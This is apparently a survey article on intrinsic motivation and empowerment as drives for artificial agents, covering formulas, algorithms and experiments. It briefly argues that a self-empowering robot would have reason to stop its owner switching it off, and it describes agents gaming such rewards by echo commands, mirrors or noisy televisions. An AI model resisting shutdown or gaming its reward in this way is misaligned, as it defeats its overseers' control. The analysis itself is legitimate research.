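# Intrinsic motivation and empowerment as drives for artificial agents, and whether they can stand in for human values

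## What intrinsic motivation is, and what is being asked of it

In artificial intelligence, intrinsic motivation is a reward that an agent computes from its own experience, with no task set from outside. In the familiar example of curiosity, a robot that earns reward whenever its predictions improve will look for things it can learn. Researchers first wanted such drives because they make machines explore. A more ambitious hope is that such a drive could partly stand in for human values, either by making an agent behave well of its own accord or by letting it help people without knowing what they want.

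### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

Most work on these drives uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the readings of a robot's sensors, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward over time.

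The usual objective, which Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, set out in full, is to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_{t}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now is worth 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29, today. An agent with this objective will give up a small reward now for a large one later. It will also try to bring its surroundings under some control, since the states it passes through determine what it earns.

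This scheme doesn't specify where the reward comes from. The standard diagram draws it as an arrow from the environment to the agent. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) explains that the "agent" is only the component that learns, and its "environment" includes the rest of the animal or robot. He says people often misread the diagram as meaning that reward must come from the outside world. In an animal, part of the nervous system issues the rewards. The learning procedure works the same way whether the reward reflects a pat on the head or a surprising noise.

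An extrinsic reward is one that a designer or user attaches to a particular task or outcome, such as points in a game. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime and uses no hidden properties of the environment. Intrinsic rewards are most clearly useful where extrinsic rewards are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player moves between rooms and scores only by finding an object or reaching the exit. An agent that explores by random moves almost never scores, so it has almost no reward to learn from. An intrinsic reward lets it learn before it has scored.

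In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan use the example of a child's homework to distinguish intrinsic from internal motivation. A child who does homework to avoid punishment has an external reason. One who does it to get a certain job as an adult has an internal reason, but is still extrinsically motivated because the homework is a means to something else. Only a child who enjoys the problems is intrinsically motivated. For machines, they propose a stricter test, taken from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne: an activity's interest must depend mainly on comparing pieces of information (what the agent perceives now against what it perceived before, or expected), regardless of what that information means. A robot that seeks surprising situations of any kind meets this test, but one that seeks a charging point does not, because its reward depends on a particular sensor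 measuring battery level.

Barto doubts that the line between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation is so sharp. In simulations, he and his colleagues searched through many possible reward functions and scored each by how well the agents that learned from it fared across varied environments. Functions that also rewarded generally useful behaviour could score higher than those that rewarded only meeting basic needs. On his account, eating and exploring both serve survival, but exploring does so less directly and less certainly. That may well be right about animals, but an engineer can use a rougher distinction, based on whether somebody attached the reward to a chosen outcome.

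Oudeyer and Kaplan's condition about meaning matters more here, because a reward that doesn't depend on what its signals mean has no term for anyone's welfare. A person affects the calculation only as a source of sensor readings, as any object does. If an agent with such a reward treats people well, that must result from how it pursues the reward in a world with people in it.

### Where the idea came from

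Psychologists studied intrinsic motivation before computer scientists did. In the middle of the twentieth century, Clark Hull's drive theory held that animals act to reduce bodily deficits such as hunger and thirst, and learn whatever reduces them. Barto recounts findings that did not fit this theory well. Hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without being offered food. Robert White argued in 1959 that play, exploration and the handling of objects are all part of a striving for competence, by which he meant effective interaction with the environment. Karl Groos had expressed a similar idea in a 1901 treatise on play, which described a demand "to be ourselves the producers of effects". Berlyne instead emphasized novelty and surprise,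 and thought moderate amounts were the most attractive. Curiosity in artificial agents descends from Berlyne's idea, while White's idea of competence resembles empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future.

Edward Deci then found a way to measure intrinsic motivation in people. In a 1971 experiment, described in *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019), participants worked on spatial puzzles over three sessions. In the second session, Deci paid one group a dollar for each puzzle solved. In the first and third, he left everyone alone for eight minutes with magazines and more puzzles, and secretly timed how long they kept working on the puzzles. The paid group lost more interest between the first and third sessions than the unpaid group. There were only 24 participants and the effect was marginal, and Ryan and colleagues call the study underpowered.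 Even so, later researchers adopted free choice without any incentive as the standard test of intrinsic motivation. Deci suggested that pay can reduce people's interest in a task, whereas in reinforcement learning a designer can simply add an intrinsic reward to an extrinsic one.

Jürgen Schmidhuber brought curiosity into computing with agents that carry a "world model", a module that learns to predict what the agent will observe next. At first he rewarded the agent for the model's errors, so that it would seek out whatever the model predicted badly, learn it, and move on. But pure noise never becomes predictable, so such an agent could keep observing it forever. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) therefore rewarded improvement in prediction instead. It tested the idea in an artificial world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable.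 The model's errors on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

Developmental roboticists, who try to build robots that learn somewhat as infants do, applied the idea to physical robots. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, put a robot on a baby's play mat among objects that it could learn to handle, and rewarded it for learning progress. The robot began with what was easy to learn, moved on to harder things, and avoided situations in which it could learn nothing. They wanted such a drive partly because a robot that learns throughout its life should come to perform thousands of tasks, and nobody will write thousands of reward functions by hand.

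### Entropy and mutual information

Many of these drives are quantities from information theory, and two definitions are enough to follow them. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $Y$ that takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$, it is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability ½, each of which contributes ½ × 1, so its entropy is 1 bit: one yes-or-no answer settles how it fell. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right. A coin with two heads has none.

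Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

Here $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $Z$ is known. For example, suppose a button lights a lamp 90% of the time when an agent presses it, and the lamp never lights otherwise. If the agent presses at random on half of all occasions, the lamp comes on 45% of the time, so its entropy is 0.99 bits. If you know that the agent didn't press, you know that the lamp is off. If you know that it did, your uncertainty is 0.47 bits, the same as for the biased coin. The average over the two cases is 0.23 bits, so the mutual information between the press and the lamp is 0.99 − 0.23 = 0.76 bits. It would be 1 bit if the button were perfectly reliable and 0 if it were disconnected.

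The figure depends on how often the agent presses the button as well as on the wiring. If the agent presses only one time in ten, the figure drops to 0.39 bits. If it presses every time, the figure is zero, since an action that never varies carries no information. Empowerment avoids this dependence by taking the highest value that any pattern of pressing could reach. The button's purpose doesn't affect the figure. If the button set off a fire alarm instead of lighting the lamp, or gave an electric shock to somebody in the next room, the figure would still be 0.76 bits.

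### Why anyone would want a substitute for values

A machine that acts on people's behalf needs an objective. The obvious candidate is whatever those people value, but it is hard to build those values into the machine.

Writing a reward function by hand goes wrong more often than one might expect, even for narrow tasks. Aubret and colleagues observe that hand-built reward functions often contain errors that nobody foresaw, and that building them usually takes an expert. They give the example of rewarding a navigating agent at each step for getting closer to its goal. To do this, the designer has to be able to compute the shortest path, which already solves the problem. Writing a reward function for a good friendship or a fair division of the housework would be at least as hard.

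The alternative is to have the machine infer people's values from their behaviour. But the same behaviour fits many different values. A woman who takes the stairs every morning may like the exercise or be afraid of lifts, or the lift may be broken, and a helpful machine would respond differently in each case. People also act against their own wishes. A smoker who badly wants to stop still buys cigarettes, and a machine that inferred his values from his purchases would keep him supplied with them.

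The machine could instead learn from ratings, with people scoring its outputs and training steering it towards whatever scores well. Developers train chatbots this way, and it works well enough to be useful. But raters can judge only what they can check. When a wrong answer is more convincing than a right one, raters will score the wrong one higher, and this problem should get worse as the work becomes harder for them to follow. These difficulties don't prove that a machine cannot learn human values, but they explain the appeal of a drive that doesn't require it to.

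An intrinsic drive seems to avoid these difficulties. Its formula is short, experts don't have to rewrite it for each new environment, and nobody has to report a preference. But because the measure uses no information about what people care about, it can't distinguish a lamp from an electric shock, as the button example showed.

### Two proposals

Two proposals rely on this appeal. They are easy to confuse because they can use the same mathematics, but they differ in whose future the agent measures.

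One proposal is to let the agent follow its own drive and expect decent behaviour to result. In a world with other agents, much of what an agent can do or learn depends on them. A cooperative partner lets it do more, and a partner who has come to harm is no longer useful. An agent that cared only about its own influence might therefore share, communicate and keep its neighbours in good condition. Behaviour that benefits another agent, whatever produces it, is called prosocial, and the proposal rests on the unproven assumption that the drive alone will produce it. Belikov draws an encouraging analogy with single cells, which build bodies without a plan of the whole, but this doesn't show that artificial agents will behave prosocially. He lists communication and cooperation among the open questions about intrinsically motivated agents, and offers experiments to investigate them.

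The other proposal is a human-empowerment objective, under which an AI maximises a person's empowerment, or a related measure of that person's power, instead of its own. Helping the person is then the AI's goal rather than a by-product. The argument is that someone with more options can use them for whatever she values, so the AI need not find out what that is. A household robot with this objective would move a chair that blocks the kitchen cupboards without knowing whether its owner wanted tea or flour. It would still need to know that she cannot easily step over the chair. The robot therefore has to learn about her abilities instead of her values, which may be easier.

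The same robot with the other kind of objective moves the chair if the chair is in the robot's own way. It may still help its owner as long as she charges its battery. But if she starts switching it off, its drive gives it a reason to stop her.

An agent that pursues its own empowerment and an assistant that empowers people need different evidence. If simulated agents that pursue their own empowerment turn out to share food, that supports self-interested drives, but it doesn't show whether a person with more options gets more of what she wants. If people enjoy working with an assistant that widens their options, that doesn't show how the assistant would behave if it were widening its own. An agent that follows its own drive has to be tested where it no longer needs anyone's cooperation, while tests of an assistant that empowers people have to cover cases where its user has no use for the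 extra options or where they leave someone else worse off.

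## Empowerment: the definition and how it is computed

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 in two papers, *Empowerment* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted something that might guide an animal between the rare events that determine whether it survives and reproduces. One wrong action can kill, and populations are often small, so natural selection alone can hardly adapt an animal's behaviour to every situation it may meet. They supposed that animals also have a general measure of how good a situation is to be in, which would give a rough early estimate of their prospects.

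Such a measure would have to be local, meaning that an animal could work it out from its near future without knowing the whole world. It would also have to be universal, with one definition for every kind of body and surroundings. A bacterium's sugar supply, a chimpanzee's rank and a person's bank balance are each specific to one kind of creature, but having more of any of them means having more options. Players of the board game Othello similarly prefer positions that leave them more possible moves, other things being equal. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

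An agent's control depends on how many different results its actions can have. If it has a hundred actions that all lead to the same result, it has no control. Whether two results are the same depends on what one looks at. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the same page showing, but the two feel different. Klyubin and colleagues count only the differences that the agent itself can perceive. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect, this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can detect the firing.

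### The formula

To put a number on perceptible influence, they treated the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a sequence of actions into the world, and its own sensors receive the result. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the agent could get through it. For an agent in state $s$ with a horizon of $n$ steps, it is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; O_{t+n} \mid s)$$

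Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions beginning now, at time $t$, and $O_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading when the sequence ends. The maximum runs over $p(a^n)$, that is, over every way of spreading probability across the possible sequences. Written out, the mutual information is

$$I(A^n; O_{t+n} \mid s) = \sum_{a^n,\,o} p(a^n)\, p(o \mid a^n, s)\, \log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a^n, s)}{p(o \mid s)}$$

where $p(o \mid a^n, s)$ is the probability of reading $o$ after the sequence $a^n$, and $p(o \mid s)$ is the average of that probability over all the sequences. A sequence contributes most when it leads to readings that would otherwise be unlikely. The agent's body and surroundings fix $p(o \mid a^n, s)$, and empowerment depends on nothing else, since the maximisation removes the effect of the agent's habits. If nothing the agent does changes what it senses, the value is 0 bits.

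The 2005 formula has no $s$ because it averages over all the states the agent might be in, which can hide control that the agent has. Suppose somebody wires a lamp's switch upside down on half of all days. Averaged over days, the switch's position has no relation to the lamp, so the agent's empowerment is 0 bits, but it is 1 bit if the agent knows today's wiring. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, worked out a state-dependent version, whose value is never lower than the averaged one. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) points out that an agent needs this version to choose where to go, because the averaged version gives every state the same value.

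### A grid world

When actions have deterministic results, knowing the action sequence removes all uncertainty about the result, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the result. That entropy is greatest when all the results the agent can bring about are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of those results.

In Klyubin and colleagues' example, an agent on an endless square grid can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. Within $n$ steps it can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells. The same counting gives values for more cramped places:

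| Where the agent stands | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 61 cells, 5.93 bits |
| Corner of a large room | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits |
| Middle of a long corridor one cell wide | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 11 cells, 3.46 bits |
| Dead end of such a corridor | 2 cells, 1.00 bit | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |

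With a horizon of one step, empowerment is the same in the corner and the corridor. With a longer horizon, it is higher in the corner, because the room opens out in two directions.

If the open floor is slippery, the agent might reach its intended cell 80% of the time and each of the other four cells 5% of the time. It can still reach five cells in one step, but its empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 1.20, about the same as if it could choose between two or three certain results. If it slips so often that all five cells are equally likely whatever it does, its empowerment is zero, although it still moves about as much as before.

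### Computing it in small worlds

With noise, some actions may be more informative than others, and finding the best mixture takes a search. For worlds with a short list of actions and readings, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It begins by giving every action sequence the same probability, and then computes for each sequence $a$ how far its results stand out from the average:

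$$D(a) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\, \log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a)}{p(o)}$$

It multiplies the probability of each sequence by $2^{D(a)}$, rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1, recomputes the average and repeats. Sequences with distinctive results gain probability, which makes their results less distinctive. The process converges when all sequences still in use have the same $D$, and that common value is the capacity.

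The button example shows again how this works. Pressing the button lights a lamp nine times in ten, and the lamp never lights otherwise. If the agent presses half the time, $D$ is 0.65 bits for pressing and 0.86 for not pressing. Pressing is less distinctive because it sometimes leaves the lamp off, as not pressing always does. The first round of the algorithm therefore lowers the probability of pressing from 50% to 46.4%. Later rounds converge on 45.6%, where $D$ is 0.763 bits for both actions, only slightly more than the average of 0.758 bits when the agent presses half the time.

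The amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon. Five actions over ten steps make 9,765,625 sequences, and the algorithm needs the probability of every reading after each sequence. In continuous worlds it has to estimate these quantities by sampling, which takes too much computation for a robot to do while it acts, according to *Efficient Empowerment* (2015).

### Weak pushes and water-filling

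Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, give a shortcut for continuous systems in which the agent's pushes are small. The method first simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing. It then uses the chain rule of calculus to compute how much a slight push at each moment would shift each part of the later state. These sensitivities form a matrix. Small pushes have roughly proportional effects, so multiplying the pushes by the matrix gives the change in the later state, to which the method adds random disturbances with a normal distribution. The capacity of such a channel is a textbook result:

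$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\sigma_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \sigma_i = P}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2(1 + \rho_i \sigma_i)$$

Each $i$ stands for an independent direction in which the agent can shift the future state. The number $\rho_i$, which comes from the singular values of the matrix, measures how strongly the state responds in that direction. The agent divides a total effort $P$ among these directions, and $\sigma_i$ is the part it puts into direction $i$.

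The best split of effort follows a rule called water-filling. The rule pictures a tank whose floor has height $1/\rho_i$ under direction $i$. If the tank holds an amount of water equal to the total effort $P$, the depth over each part of the floor is the effort to spend on that direction. With two directions, $\rho_1 = 4$ and $\rho_2 = 1$, the floor heights are 0.25 and 1. If the total effort is 0.5, the agent spends all of it on the first direction, and the capacity is 0.79 bits. If the total effort is 1, the water surface rises to 1.125, so the agent spends 0.875 on the first direction and 0.125 on the second, and the capacity is 1.17 bits.

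Both the noise and the limit on effort are necessary. If a continuous world has no noise, the agent's push could be worked out from the final state with unlimited precision, and Belikov shows that empowerment then becomes infinite. Without a limit on effort, an agent could raise its empowerment by pushing harder. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the agent's sensor to keep the capacity finite. This is reasonable for a real sensor, but the number of bits then depends partly on how much noise the designer assumes.

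The formula also shows that an agent will seek places where small pushes make large differences later, because empowerment is high there. Empowerment is high for a pendulum balanced upright, where a light touch decides which way it falls, but not for one hanging straight down. The shortcut loses accuracy when pushes are strong, and Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an efficient method for arbitrary systems.

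### Learning it from experience

Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende brought neural networks to the problem in 2015, with a method that bounds the mutual information from below. Belikov sets out a simple one-step version of the derivation. It relies on the fact that mutual information is symmetric. Instead of measuring how well the action predicts the next state $s'$, one can measure how well the next state reveals the action:

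$$I_\pi(A; S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

The average, $\mathbb{E}$, is over what happens when the agent follows its policy $\pi$. The agent knows $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability with which it chose its action. It doesn't know $p(a \mid s, s')$, the probability that this action was the one behind the change from $s$ to $s'$, so it trains a network $q(a \mid s, s')$ to guess this from its own record of states and actions. Errors in $q$ can only lower the average. The shortfall equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is never negative. It follows that

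$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)\right] \le I_\pi(A; S' \mid s) \le \mathcal{E}(s)$$

and the agent can take the quantity in brackets as its reward at each step:

$$r = \log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

If an agent moves in each of the four directions with equal probability, its next position on open floor shows which move it made. A well-trained $q$ therefore assigns that move a probability of 1, and the reward is $0 - \log_2 \tfrac14$, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the four moves run into a wall and leave the agent where it was. After either of these, a well-trained $q$ assigns each of the two a probability of ½, and the reward is 1 bit. The average reward in the corner is 1.5 bits, so the agent learns to prefer the open floor.

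The network predicts actions because that is usually easier than predicting states. Many states may follow from the present one, but few actions would explain a given change. A reward for single steps can still miss influence that several actions have together. Belikov's example amounts to a lamp that lights after two button choices only if the choices differ. An agent that doesn't remember its first choice gets no reward for either step, although its two-step empowerment is 1 bit. For the reward to capture this influence, the agent would have to remember its actions, and $q$ would have to predict the whole sequence.

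### What an agent could do and what it does

The learned reward estimates the information shared between the actions an agent actually takes and their outcomes. This quantity is the agent's effective empowerment, which Belikov calls on-policy empowerment, and it can be lower than the capacity. The agent in the corner has an effective empowerment of 1.5 bits when it tries all four moves equally often. It would reach its capacity of 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable positions (three), by trying the two blocked moves less often.

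The difference can be much larger. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) stress in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that the distribution of actions that achieves the capacity is not the one the agent follows. An agent that maximises capacity can work out that the middle of a room offers the most options, go there and stop. Its choice in each state is then fixed, so its effective empowerment is zero. To earn the learned reward, an agent has to keep varying its actions. Belikov imagines that an agent with a notebook may learn to fill it with random symbols, because each symbol leaves a readable trace.

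Measuring influence from ordinary behaviour also risks mistaking cause for effect. In another of Belikov's examples, a dealer stacks cards on a table while a robot waves left for each red card and right for each black one. The final stack shows which way the robot waved each time, so the waves and the final state share one bit per card, even though the robot did nothing to the cards. Klyubin and colleagues rule this out by defining empowerment with actions that come from a source of randomness unconnected to anything else in the world.

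That definition makes the agent fix the whole sequence of actions before it sees the result of any of them. Engineers call this open-loop control, and in an unpredictable world the definition understates what an agent can do. Suppose that one of two buttons, chosen at random, is connected to a lamp, and a label shows which. If the agent must choose before seeing the label, pressing either button works half the time, and its influence over the lamp is 0.32 bits. If it can look first, it can reliably turn the lamp on or leave it off, so its influence is 1 bit.

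A closed-loop version lets each action depend on everything the agent has observed so far. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define it with directed information, which adds up, step by step, what the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what earlier states already revealed:

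$$I(A \to S \mid s) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t}; S_t \mid S_{0:t-1})$$

Maximising this over all policies, including those that react to events, gives a value at least as large as the open-loop value, since a fixed sequence of actions is also a policy. In a deterministic world, the value is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories.

### What single agents do

The earliest experiments mapped empowerment across simple worlds. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an open grid and computed five-step empowerment around it. A fixed box blocked the agent's way and lowered the values nearby from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86. When the agent could push the box and see its position, the same formula gave values nearby of up to 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of the agent's position and the box's. In a ten-by-ten maze, ten-step empowerment was highest, at 6.41 bits, in cells from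 which the agent could reach 85 of the 100 cells. It was generally higher where the average distance to the rest of the maze was short. An agent that moves towards higher empowerment will therefore leave dead ends for well-connected places.

In a 2008 experiment, Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to control a standard test system from control theory, a pole hinged to a cart that rolls along a track. At each step the agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. To compute a state's empowerment, they simulated all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes from 625 slightly different starting points, sorted the pole's final angle into 101 bins, and calculated the capacity with Blahut's algorithm to within 0.0001 bits. The agent always chose the push that led to the state with the higher ten-step empowerment.

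The agent balanced the pole, although balancing was not part of its objective. An upright pole can still go either way, but one that leans beyond a critical angle will fall whatever the agent does, so the agent's empowerment there is zero. Maximizing empowerment didn't quite match the usual balancing task, because some states in which the pole leaned but was swinging back towards the vertical had 0.07 bits more empowerment than the upright position. The agent could not reach those states by its own pushes, however. Tiomkin and colleagues later balanced an inverted pendulum using empowerment values from their matrix method and the same greedy rule for choosing each action.

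In a 2014 paper, Salge and colleagues described an agent that could rearrange a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by *Minecraft*. They estimated its empowerment from a sample of action sequences, which is much faster than trying them all and works well where the result of every action is certain. In one experiment they gave the agent different bodies, and it left recognisably different landscapes. In another they added hazards, and the agent's changes to the world first kept it alive and then made more of the world accessible to it. This self-protection follows from the definition of empowerment, because no action has any effect after death and a dead agent's empowerment is therefore zero.

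The same measure can be used to design parts of an agent's body. In *Keep Your Options Open*, an evolutionary algorithm designed a sensor for an agent on a grid with a signal source in the middle. The algorithm could place up to 20 detectors in a square 21 cells wide, and it kept the layouts with the highest four-step empowerment after subtracting a small penalty for each detector. Up to 11 cells from the source, the best layouts were compact blobs that registered roughly where the agent was. From 12 cells outwards, they were thin arcs that registered only the direction of the source.

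In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the model of the world. An agent that has to learn its model must explore first, and Salge and colleagues concede in their introduction to the field that empowerment isn't designed to make it do so. An agent already in a state of high empowerment has no reason to explore other states. Others have argued that empowerment would still lead to exploration, because an agent must understand its surroundings to control them.

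Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested whether an empowerment-like reward helps exploration in three grid worlds where an agent earned an extrinsic reward only at the end. They compared an ordinary reinforcement learner with two agents that also had an intrinsic reward. The curious agent was rewarded for novelty. The empowerment-like agent was rewarded when knowing its action improved the prediction of what it would sense next, and this reward should be high where actions matter. Each agent had ten training runs in each world. In a chain of three rooms, the ordinary learner needed 6.7 million steps on average to succeed reliably, the empowerment-like agent 670,000 and the curious agent 330,000. In a corridor with a key, the empowerment-like agent was fastest, with 210,000 steps against 250,000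 for the ordinary learner and 280,000 for the curious agent. In the third world, where the agent had to carry a key to a locked door, the three did not differ significantly. This is some evidence that an empowerment-like reward can help exploration, but its link to true empowerment rests on three assumptions that Massari and colleagues argue for but do not test.

### Where the measure goes wrong

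The designer has to choose the horizon, and the choice can determine what the agent does. Suppose an agent is in the middle of a three-by-three room, with a doorway in one corner that opens onto a long corridor to a large hall. With a horizon of two steps, the agent can reach all nine cells of the room, so its empowerment is 3.17 bits. In the corridor it would be 2.32 bits. The agent therefore stays where it is, because the hall is too far away to affect the calculation. A very long horizon can make every position equally good. In an open ten-by-ten room, the agent can get from any cell to any other within 18 steps, so with an 18-step horizon its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and it has no reason to move.

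The choice of sensor matters just as much. When Klyubin and colleagues let their agent push the box but removed the box's position from its sensor, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere on the map, so the box had no effect on it. In the pole experiment they measured only the angle of the pole. If they had measured only the position of the cart, the pole would have affected empowerment only to the extent that its swinging moved the cart. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* makes this choice explicit with a matrix that selects which parts of the state the agent seeks to control. The formula may be universal, but an engineer still has to decide what to apply it to, and that decision can build in much of the task specification that the drive was supposed to make unnecessary.

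An agent can get high empowerment by sending itself useless signals, even through a sensibly chosen sensor. *Empowerment* noted in 2005 that a creature living in total darkness would keep its eyes if it could make flashes and see them, whether or not the flashes were useful. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an online essay that argues for empowerment as an objective for AI, gives two modern examples. An agent in a world made of text could use an echo command, which prints back whatever it types, and an agent in a three-dimensional world could stand in front of a mirror. Either would give the agent a nearly perfect channel from its actions to its senses. Typing ten characters on a 64-key keyboard and seeing them echoed on the screen gives 60 bits of empowerment, ten times as much as taking five free steps across an open floor.

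The essay proposes measuring the agent's influence on the state of the world instead of on its own observations. Researchers use both versions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the sensor reading as its default endpoint, while Tiomkin and colleagues use the state. Switching to the state solves the mirror problem, since the position of the agent's body is part of the state whether or not the agent can see it. It doesn't clearly solve the echo problem, because the text on the screen is also part of the state. Belikov describes an agent that gets stuck flipping a switch with very many settings, each of which is a real state of the world. Measuring influence on states also requires knowing them, and an agent with limited senses may not, so the proposal gives up some of the locality that Klyubin and colleagues wanted.

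A calculation of empowerment can credit an agent with control that it doesn't know how to use. Suppose a safe opens to a six-digit code. Some sequence of six key presses opens it, so a calculation that starts from the true state of the world gives any agent at the keypad 1 bit of control over the door, whether or not it knows the code. Most experiments calculate empowerment this way because the true state is available in the simulator. Taking the agent's own uncertainty into account can correct the error. If the agent regards a million codes as equally likely, any one attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe, and the agent's control over the door falls to about half a millionth of a bit.

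That correction fails when the obstacle is limited computing power rather than ignorance. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* observes that some fairly short sequences of output would give anyone who sent them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The public key of such an account already determines the private key that unlocks it. An ideal reasoner with the public key would have no uncertainty left, so the formula would count the money as within its reach. A real agent can't compute the private key in any useful amount of time. The essay suggests counting only the states that an agent could feasibly bring about, which requires a model of what the agent can compute. Effective empowerment avoids the problem more simply by leaving out sequences that the agent never produces, but it also leaves out a fire escape that the agent could easily use and never has.

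## Curiosity and other drives built from information theory

Besides empowerment, the main intrinsic drives reward learning, variety, predictability or a repertoire of distinct skills. A designer can use any of them alone or add it to the reward for a task, in which case the agent's total reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t$$

where $r^{e}_t$ is the extrinsic reward, $r^{i}_t$ is the intrinsic one and $\beta$ sets the weight of the drive.

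### Prediction error and the noisy television

In the simplest form of curiosity, the agent earns reward for being wrong. A network $f$ predicts the next state from the present state and the action, and the reward is the squared distance between the prediction and what happens:

$$r^{i}_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t) \rVert^2$$

Schmidhuber's first curious agents were rewarded for prediction error, which causes problems when the error cannot be reduced. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data would reduce. An agent that seeks prediction error earns reward for both. In the standard example, such an agent can keep watching a television showing static indefinitely.

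Suppose a television shows one of ten pictures at random at each step. Prediction error can be measured as surprise, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the agent gave to the picture it then saw. The best possible prediction gives each picture a probability of one in ten, so the surprise stays at 3.32 bits per picture however long the agent watches. Next to the television, a slideshow runs through the same ten pictures in a fixed order. The agent's surprise there also starts at 3.32 bits, but it drops to 0.15 bits once the agent gives the correct next picture a probability of 90%, and to 0.01 bits at 99%. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore leaves the slideshow and watches the television.

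The television can also distract the agent from a task. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, watching it forever is worth 0.332 / (1 − 0.99), or 33.2. An exit that gives a reward of 30 and ends the run is worth less, so the agent has no reason to leave. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that any persistent exploration bonus can bias the final policy in this way. Designers can reduce the risk by shrinking $\beta$ over time.

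Another remedy is to predict only the features of a scene that the agent's actions affect. To find them, the designer trains a network to guess the action from two successive states, as in the learned estimate of empowerment. Prediction error is then measured in that network's internal features instead of in the raw state. Static on a screen across the room carries no information about the agent's last move, so the features should leave it out. Belikov calls this an easy workaround, but it can fail if the static appears only when the agent presses a button, because the static then carries information about the action and the features may keep it.

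Hou and colleagues tested this case in MountainCar, a standard problem in which an agent drives a car in a valley. They gave the agent an extra action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited. An agent with action-based features visited 90.9% of the regions without the extra action and 12.8% with it.

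### Rewarding what the agent learns

Schmidhuber's answer to the noise problem in 1991 was to reward improvement in prediction instead of error. If $f_k$ is the model before an update and $f_{k+1}$ the model after it, the reward for learning progress is

$$r^{i} = \lVert s' - f_k(s,a) \rVert - \lVert s' - f_{k+1}(s,a) \rVert$$

where $s'$ is the next state. At the television, the agent's best prediction has a surprise of 3.32 bits before an update and 3.32 bits after it, so the reward is zero. At the slideshow, the agent earns 3.17 bits in all while its surprise falls from 3.32 to 0.15. It then has little left to learn and looks elsewhere.

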